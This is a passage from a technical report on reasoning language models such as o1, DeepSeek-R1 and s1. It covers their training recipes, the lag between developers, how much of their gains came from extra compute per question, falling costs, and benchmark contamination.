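The starting model also matters, because this kind of reinforcement learning can only build on answers that the model already sometimes gets right. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and, under the formula, the model learns nothing from that question. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for a model that solves it 1% of the time.

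### From R1-Zero to R1

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and voting over 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. OpenAI had reported 74.4% and 83.3% for o1 on the same two measures in September 2024. The single-attempt gain of 2.6 logits is cleaner evidence about reasoning training than the 3.3-logit gap between GPT-4o and o1, because it compares the same model before and after training. Some of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required form, which base models often fail to do.

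R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model also began to revisit its own steps. In one published sample, an intermediate version tries to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and returns to the original equation. OpenAI's researchers had described much the same behaviour in o1.

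R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought. Many came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and another model had rewritten them to be readable.
2. It ran the same reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy.
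3. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 800,000.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts. Mathematics and code still had automatic checks, while neural networks judged how helpful and harmless the other answers were.

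R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500, where o1 scored 96.4%. It scored about four points below o1 on GPQA Diamond and 17 points below on SimpleQA, the test of factual recall. On GPQA it even scored slightly below R1-Zero's 73.3%.

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had failed. One was to reward each correct step rather than the final answer, which failed partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether it is right. The other was a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, in which a second network scores partial solutions. It failed because there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and because the second network was hard to train. Chollet had guessed that o3 used roughly this kind of search. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not rule the approach out, but it had matched o1 on AIME without any search, which makes Lambert's simpler account of o3 more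 plausible.

### Small models and s1

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, with no reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, more than o1-preview.

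Muennighoff and colleagues tried to find out how few examples they needed to fine-tune a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, including AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed questions that overlapped with their tests, badly formatted ones, and any that two ordinary Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours.

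DeepSeek had used a base model of the same size and family, so four ways of treating it can be compared.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini (s1) | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| 800,000 examples, most of them R1's | 72.6% | 62.1% |

With an added technique for making the model reason longer, s1 reached 56.7% on AIME. Training on 1,000 randomly picked questions gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, and training on all 59,000 gave little improvement. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely taught it to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knew. How far this is also true of reinforcement learning is disputed.

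In the last two rows, the 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same as QwQ when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 25 points higher when trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek concluded that such distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation also reproduced o1's uneven gains, which were largest on contest problems. Training on R1's examples added 2.0 logits on AIME but only 0.5 on GPQA, compared with ordinary instruction training. The same pattern in another developer's model suggests that it comes from the training rather than from something particular to OpenAI.

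### The lag on Epoch AI's index

R1's results on the practice exams show that single exams are a poor way to measure who was behind whom. The ECI is a better way, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% uncertainty interval for each model.

| Model | Release of tested version | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sept 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
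| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 142.7–147.6 |

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and scored higher, but it stayed below o1. R1's interval lies just below o1's, so R1 was very likely the weaker model, but it overlaps with o1-preview's, which makes R1's lead over o1-preview less certain.

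The first model from another developer to get a higher estimate than o1 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 104 days later. The first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to do so was Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model, after 220 days. These figures are cautious because they count only models with estimates above o1's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days and the updated R1 after 162, and the intervals are wide enough that either may already have matched it.

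The lag also depends on the starting date. The table's figure of 104 days is based on the versions that Epoch AI tested. The lag is 110 days by the first publication dates that Epoch AI lists, 5 December for o1 and 25 March for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is 194 days if it starts in September, when OpenAI first published o1's scores. The 194 days are a better measure of how far ahead OpenAI's research was, and the 104 days are a better measure of how long customers had no equal alternative.

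R1 came out only 34 days after o1, which makes it look closer than it was. It was 3.0 points short, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024:

3.0 / 14 ≈ 0.21 years, or about 77 days

Adding this to the 34 days puts R1 about 111 days behind, or just under four months. That agrees with later averages for open-weight models. Epoch AI put their typical lag at three months in an earlier edition of the index, and its *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding of four months.

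By the index's history, rivals appear to have matched o1 faster than GPT-4 but more slowly than almost every leading model since. Epoch AI ranks o1's lead of just over three months as the second longest, after GPT-4's lead of about a year. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

The lag also depends on the test, and was shortest where a program can most easily check the answer. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that DeepSeek's updated R1 was four months behind the best American models on the hardest MATH problems, five months behind on GPQA and eleven months behind on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

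### Why the followers were so quick

Perhaps the recipe was simple and the base models had become capable enough for it to work. If so, it should work for people with few resources, on models from several developers, and with different versions of the algorithm. It should also have failed on earlier, weaker models.

Within a week of R1's release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on only 8,000 MATH problems, using PPO instead of GRPO. Mercer and colleagues report that its AIME score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3% and that its chains of thought lengthened, as R1-Zero's had. They add that researchers who tried similar methods two years earlier got far worse results, presumably because the base models were not good enough. If a model gets every sampled answer wrong, training has no correct answers to reinforce, which would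 explain that failure. But 33.3% was still far below o1's score, and DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% after 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The idea may have been simple, but matching o1 with it still took a very large base model.

Alternatively, other developers may have been working on the same approach before September 2024. DeepSeek had already published GRPO and used reinforcement learning on mathematics by then. The ten weeks between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview are also a short time to start from nothing. The shared release date of R1 and Kimi k1.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, since two companies that both started on the day of OpenAI's announcement might also finish together. Training records dated before September would settle the matter, but none are public.

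The remaining possibility is that the other developers learned from o1 itself, either from what OpenAI had published about it or from the text it produced. Competitors could start out knowing from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and improved with scale. *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 with introducing the approach and says that no earlier method had matched it. Learning from o1 almost certainly helped, though nobody can say how many months it saved.

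The more contentious version is that other developers copied o1's outputs. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models. OpenAI published no proof at the time, and DeepSeek denied the claim. s1 shows that such copying would need little text, but s1 used Gemini's visible chains of thought, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May, some users thought its style had moved from GPT-4o's towards Gemini's and took this as a sign of distillation. Similar style is weak evidence, and it concerns the May update rather than the original R1.

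R1-Zero is the main reason to doubt that copying explains the result. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, the rise from 15.6% to 71.0% came from reinforcement learning with checked answers alone. The Hong Kong experiment supports this on a small scale. It used a model from the Qwen2.5 family, which came out a week after o1-preview, too early for its training data to contain much of o1's output, and reinforcement learning still doubled the model's score. Distillation could have improved DeepSeek's base model or the examples used for R1, but the large gain does not seem to have required it. The most directly supported explanation is that base models were ready for this kind of training, and OpenAI's demonstration may explain why so many developers tried it in the same few months.

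### Copying and the frontier

If o1 lifted the frontier above its old trend in 2024, R1 did not change that by matching o1 in 2025. But the fast replication does help in judging how much the jump depended on OpenAI. If the base models were ready or other developers were already working on similar models, someone else would probably have produced a similar jump within a year or so. It could have taken much longer if those developers needed o1 as proof that the approach worked.

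A jump does not imply a lasting lead either. OpenAI lost first place on the index to Gemini 2.5 Pro and regained it 16 days later with the released o3. Such dates can also understate a lead, because a rival that trains on the leader's outputs may match its latest model without being able to build the next one. Mowshowitz argued that if DeepSeek had relied on distillation, it might be four to eight months behind in its released models but more than twelve months behind in its ability to advance the frontier.

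He also thought DeepSeek had been lucky in its timing, since reinforcement learning on language models still took little enough computing power in early 2025 for a company short of it to manage. He expected the shortage to hurt more later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet open-weight models still lagged by an average of only four months in May 2026.

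## How much of the gain came from spending more compute on each question

Reasoning models spend far more compute on each question than earlier models did, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better model. Some of a gain can come from more attempts at each question, and some from a longer chain of thought. The rest is the improvement that would remain if both models had the same compute. For o1, extra attempts explain very little of the jump over GPT-4o. Longer reasoning explains much more, but GPT-4o could not have used the same number of tokens nearly as well.

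### More attempts for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch results for o1 contain a rough test. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1-preview scored 44.6% with one attempt per problem.

OpenAI did not say how many tokens GPT-4o or o1-preview used, but measurements of Anthropic's models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* suggest that comparing 64 attempts by GPT-4o with one by o1-preview is roughly fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its reasoning mode multiplied the number by another ten to twenty. One answer in reasoning mode therefore used about as many tokens as 20 to 60 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o and o1-preview differed by a similar factor, GPT-4o's 64 attempts used at least as many tokens as o1-preview's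 one. The extra attempts added 4 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1-preview was 35 points ahead.

Voting did so little because it only helps on problems where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 20%. The wrong answer will usually win a vote over 64 attempts, so voting lowers the expected score on that problem. If the model instead gave the right answer in 20% of its attempts and the wrong one in 10%, voting would raise the expected score from 20% to over 90%. Evidently, few AIME problems were like this second case for GPT-4o.

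Epoch AI ran a more careful comparison on GPQA, which The Decoder reported. It had GPT-4o use more tokens through majority voting or by revising its answers. Both methods helped slightly, but even with a million output tokens GPT-4o did not come close to o1-preview. Adjusting for o1-preview's higher price per token did not close the gap either. Epoch AI extrapolated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 points behind after spending $1,000 on output. This is good evidence that o1-preview was better at equal compute, although it can't show whether reinforcement learning or better training data made the difference.

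On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the advantage at equal compute is much less clear. o1-preview scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ARC Prize needed 70 hours to run it on the 400 public tasks, compared with 30 minutes for Claude. Ryan Greenblatt's system had scored 43% with GPT-4o by generating thousands of programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt could check each program against the example grids, and repeated attempts help far more when something can pick out the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software problems. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% when at least one of 250 attempts had to succeed. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Software tests and proof checkers can find the successful attempt automatically,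 but AIME and GPQA offer no such check, so most of this gain is unavailable there.

A developer could still take a majority vote over many answers in private and report the result as a single attempt. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for leading models with its own measurements and found no evidence of this. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, well within the error of Epoch AI's 84.5% ± 2.2 points. The comparison could only detect a large effect, but voting had added just 0.7 points to o1's GPQA score, so developers had little to gain from it.

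### Making a model reason for longer

Muennighoff and colleagues changed the length of the chain of thought directly. Their s1 model, trained on 1,000 worked examples, writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker early and had the model give its best answer. To lengthen it, they suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", so the model continued. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

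Suppressing the end-of-thinking marker twice raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, and suppressing it more times raised the score to 56.7%. The test has 30 problems, so these scores represent one and two more correct answers than the original 50.0%. By the sixth suppression the score had levelled off, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. The Qwen model that s1 started from scored 26.7%, and a majority vote over 64 of its attempts still scored below s1.

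Training added 23 of the 30 points between the Qwen model and the best s1 result, and forcing the model to reason longer added the other 7. But the training examples also taught the model to write long chains of reasoning, so some of the 23 points came from more compute per question too.

Simply comparing chains of different lengths can give a misleading picture of how longer reasoning affects accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly until the reasoning was shorter than a set limit, and found that accuracy was higher when the limit was tighter. They suspected that the model tends to produce short chains when it is on the right track from the start, and longer ones when it has to correct mistakes.

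Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model can run with or without its reasoning mode. Epoch AI estimated how many times more pre-training compute (the compute for the main phase of training on text) an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and called this the "compute-equivalent gain". It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute to a family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's compute. The gain for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was about 9 times.

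The central estimate of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about tenfold, in a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold for each. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's description of the newer model as an upgrade.

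The absolute size of these factors is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, each tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond among large models. At that rate, the 28-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Epoch AI's tests would be equivalent to about 200 times the training compute (10^(28/12)), instead of 9 times. The curve for OpenAI's models is steeper, presumably because each new GPT model also had better algorithms, and the whole improvement is attributed to compute. Epoch AI warned that ignoring these algorithmic improvements could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

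### Points per tenfold

Log-linear scaling gives a convenient unit for comparing longer reasoning with more attempts:

points per tenfold = (new score − old score) / log₁₀(ratio of compute)

On the ARC puzzles, o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, which gives

11.8 / log₁₀(172) = 11.8 / 2.24 ≈ 5.3 points per tenfold

The table applies this formula to other results. The row for o1's longer reasoning on AIME uses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of OpenAI's unlabelled chart, as reported in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

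| Test and model | Source of extra compute | Ratio | Score | Points per tenfold | Logits per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | Voting | 64 | 9.3% → 13.4% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| AIME, o1-preview | Voting | 64 | 44.6% → 56.7% | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| AIME, o1 | Voting | 64 | 74.4% → 83.3% | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview | More attempts | 172 | 75.7% → 87.5% | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder | Attempts with a perfect checker | 250 | 15.9% → 56% | 17 | 0.8 |
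| AIME, o1 | Longer reasoning | about 100 | 20% → 80% | 30 | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o1 | Longer reasoning | 3.1 | 20.5% → 35% | 29 | 1.5 |

Ten times as much reasoning raised scores about four to six times as much as ten times as many votes. Measured in logits, each method's gains were similar across models and tests. The two rows for longer reasoning are the least certain, because Ord had to read his numbers off the chart and, with 100 ARC tasks, sampling error alone could put o1's gain per tenfold increase in reasoning anywhere from about 15 to 40 points.

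o3-preview's cheaper run scored 41 points above o1 at high effort. It made six attempts, each about 2.5 times as long as o1's. At the rates in the table, the longer reasoning was worth 29 × log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 12 points and the six attempts 5.3 × log₁₀(6) ≈ 4 points. Together they explain roughly 16 of the 41 points, or about half of the gain if it is calculated in logits. A better model and practice on the 300 training puzzles would account for the rest. The estimate uses o1's rate for a different model, and it may be too high because o1's own gains had started to shrink between medium and high effort.

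### Ord's argument about logarithmic charts

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published a month after the o3 announcement, Ord argued that many people had misread charts like OpenAI's. Charts of Moore's law have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means exponential progress. The charts for o1 and o3 have a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the cost by the same factor. At 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost, for instance, raising o3-preview's best ARC score from 87.5% to about 93% would have cost around $45,600 per puzzle instead of $4,560.

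Ord pointed out that the compute required usually rises this way under brute force, which means repeating the most basic approach. The brute-force curves in *Large Language Monkeys* also look straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's curve could not show that o1 was doing anything cleverer. Ord guessed that it was, because it had taken so long to develop. Epoch AI's token-matched test on GPQA supports his guess better than OpenAI's charts did.

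He also objected to the comparison of o3 with o1 on the ARC puzzles, because nobody had tested the two at the same cost. o3-preview's cheaper run used more than ten times the compute of o1 at low effort, and its expensive run more than a thousand times. At about $3,000 per puzzle, the expensive run cost a thousand times what Ord thought an untrained person would charge. He then estimated how long it would take for that cost to become reasonable. Algorithms were reducing the compute needed by a factor of about 3 a year and hardware was becoming 1.4 times cheaper, which together make a factor of about 4:

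ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years

On this view, the score showed what would be affordable around 2030, and it was a mistake to count the rise from 32% to 88% as three months of progress. Ord's best guess was that AI would exceed 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

He didn't consider reducing compute by a constant factor to be great progress when the compute required grows exponentially. A steeper line, or a curve that levels off at a higher score, would be more convincing evidence. His example of a steeper line was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. It halves the exponent of the compute required, which doubles the line's slope. He asked developers to plot old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute, next to brute force and human performance.

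### How fast the price of a score fell

The usual reply is that the price of any given score falls quickly. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the cost at about $3,000 per ARC puzzle but said inference was becoming about ten times cheaper each year. ARC Prize also expected the cost to fall sharply within months or years, and advised readers to plan for AI that could compete with human work on price.

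Ord had assumed that costs would fall by a factor of 4 a year, but on ARC-AGI-1 they soon fell much faster. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. o3-preview had scored 87.5% at about 390 times that cost using ARC Prize's current price, or about 260 times using Ord's figure of $3,000. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost about four times Ord's $3 figure for a person. At his assumed rate, that gap would close in one more year, far sooner than he had expected.

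However, the factor of 390 overstates how much cheaper ARC puzzles became to solve in general. o3-preview's expensive run was a very inefficient way to gain 12 points over its cheaper run, and a slightly better model could get the same score with far fewer attempts. The cheaper run scored 75.7% at $26 per task, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher at a little less than half the cost.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied prices across many more models. They combined Epoch AI's token counts with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

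| Test | Yearly price reduction | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best group of models and 1.7 for the weakest. To estimate how much of the fall was due to better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year, the same as Ord had assumed for algorithms.

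Earlier estimates were often higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But the price per token understates the cost of reasoning models, which use many more tokens per question. Epoch AI acknowledged this in its 2026 reply to Ord, and estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

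Epoch AI attributed the decline to developers training small models to imitate large ones (distillation), teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them on cheaper hardware with more efficient software. It also cautioned that the decline could slow once small models cannot shrink further, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because distilled models do especially well on them.

### The price of the best score rose

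New records became more expensive even as the cost of matching old scores fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. In their example, compute becomes ten times cheaper but one more point requires a hundred times as much of it, so the cost of holding the record rises tenfold. Falling prices for old scores are therefore compatible with Ord's argument, which was about the price of new records.

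Gundlach and colleagues then asked how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. They fitted the logit of the GPQA Diamond score to the date, first alone and then together with the logarithm of the price. For models with the best combinations of score and price, the logit rose by 1.30 a year without the price adjustment and 0.68 with it, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On OTIS Mock AIME, the same adjustment reduced the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2 logits a year. Surprisingly, spending mattered less on the test where reasoning models had made their largest gains. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved the AIME scores without directly raising the cost of an answer.

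The estimate of a half depends on which models one includes. Among the seven that set overall records on GPQA Diamond, the logit rose by 1.00 a year with or without the adjustment for price, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time, because prices rose over the same period. Based on the difference between the record pace of 1.00 and the adjusted rate of 0.68, higher spending would account for about a third of the progress. A reasonable estimate for GPQA is between a third and a half, though the method finds only associations.

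Spending more on a question matters less if the question is also bigger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposed measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. A model that completes a week's work will use more tokens than one that completes an hour's, but that doesn't mean it is less efficient. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from models using more compute because they were completing larger tasks, but he illustrated the idea with invented data.

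The jumps of 2024 can't be excused in the same way under his distinction, because AIME problems and ARC puzzles did not get bigger between GPT-4o and o3. All the extra compute went into doing the same task better. ARC Prize had paid people $5 per puzzle. o3-preview's cheaper run cost about five times that per puzzle, and its expensive run cost about 900 times that.

In his reply, Ord pointed to cost curves for OpenAI's models on software tasks, produced by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The curves crossed, so models with more reinforcement learning were not cheaper at every task length. Greenblatt answered that METR had produced its data by cutting runs off early, which understates what a model could achieve if it planned for a small budget, and Ord accepted the point.

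### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reasoning training might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the pass@k scores of base models with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead however large k becomes.

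The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Another group had trained these models with GRPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The original and trained versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens to hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems from Google's Minerva project, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen because they did especially well on AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind with more attempts.

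A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who gets one answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes correct chains of thought more likely without creating new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their analysis of probabilities also indicated that the base models could already produce the trained models' chains of thought. Distillation, by contrast, could bring in new reasoning patterns from a stronger model.

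With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at each problem would score 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%, at pass@1024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning chains behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Some of the base models' success is clearly real, but the AIME check covers very few problems. Pass@k is more trustworthy on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

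These results are consistent with the finding that GPT-4o failed to catch up with o1-preview by voting. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts gets full credit when k is high enough, but none from a vote. Making such rare successes reliable is a real gain in benchmark score.

The main reason to doubt the broader conclusion is that the models were small and most had trained on fairly easy problems, with far less compute than o1 or R1. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training or better exploration might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which usually means ordering problems by difficulty. GRPO learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, but practice on easier questions first could make some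 attempts at harder ones succeed. Epoch AI also maintains that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute, and cites many of METR's tasks as examples. Long tasks with many steps are a harder test of Yue and colleagues' view than contest problems, because a base model is very unlikely to complete one by luck.

Whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable affects what kind of break the reasoning models could have caused. If it only makes existing abilities reliable, its gains should run out once a model can solve on the first attempt every problem its base model could solve in hundreds of attempts. That would be a level shift, possibly spread over several models, because Yue and colleagues found that current methods were still far from this limit. A lasting change in slope would require training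 to add abilities or base models to keep improving.

### How long could reasoning training keep growing?

OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that growth this fast could not last, because the compute for reasoning training had started small and would soon catch up with the compute for training as a whole.

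OpenAI disclosed no absolute figures, so Epoch AI started from DeepSeek's R1. It put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ operations and $1 million, or about 20% of the compute for pre-training its base model. The largest training runs of any kind had by then exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times more. At ten times every four months, reasoning training grows a thousandfold a year, while the largest runs were growing only about fourfold. In powers of ten, the gap of 2.2 would therefore shrink by 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 a year:

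2.2 / 2.4 ≈ 0.9 years

Epoch AI expected that by about 2026 the compute used for reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, and thought that progress might slow as a result. Other constraints could apply earlier, such as a shortage of suitable problems or the cost of experiments. But if better data and algorithms had driven most of the gains, progress could continue after the growth in compute slowed.

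Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and beyond. This helps explain why o3 followed o1 so quickly, since a company can increase a small budget tenfold several times within a year but cannot keep doing so once the budget is large.

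Ord later added that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve scores. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning length raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, matching the effect of 100 times more reasoning would take about 100², or 10,000, times more training. He also argued that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which require extra compute on every question.

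Epoch AI agreed that much of the gain comes with longer outputs but found the factor of 10,000 hard to trust. That figure is based on a few points read off those unlabelled charts, although later comparisons between OpenAI's models were broadly consistent with it. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, accuracy rose more than twice as fast with an improved method as with GRPO for each tenfold increase in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope reduces the factor needed for the same gain from 10,000 to 100.

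The prediction about compute is hard to check because leading developers rarely disclose what they spend on reinforcement learning. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has kept rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without the slowdown that Epoch AI considered possible. Either reasoning training still had room to grow after 2025, or its growth slowed and better algorithms, better base models and higher spending per question made up the difference. Record scores cost increasingly more to achieve up to November 2025, which suggests that higher spending per question explains at least part of the continued progress.

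## 2025 and 2026: new problems, written proofs and harder successor benchmarks

When OpenAI announced o1, the AIME 2024 problems had been public for about seven months. If o1 had seen some of them in training, its score would overstate its ability and its improvement over GPT-4o. New competitions provide a check because a model can't have trained on problems that did not yet exist. Harder tests from 2025 and 2026 also show how far the gains extended beyond short answers and familiar puzzles.

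### Competitions that took place after the models came out

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich and INSAIT in Sofia, is an ongoing test of language models on new mathematics competitions. The researchers test models a few hours to a few days after each competition, too soon for developers to have trained on the problems. They averaged results over four attempts per problem, without majority voting, and covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

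One study looked for contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, by comparing each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One exam may be easier than the other, so the study used human results to adjust for difficulty. If the score needed to reach the top 5% of contestants fell by one problem between the two years, a model's score should fall by about as much. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less prominent tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Contamination is therefore the most likely explanation for the higher AIME 2024 scores.

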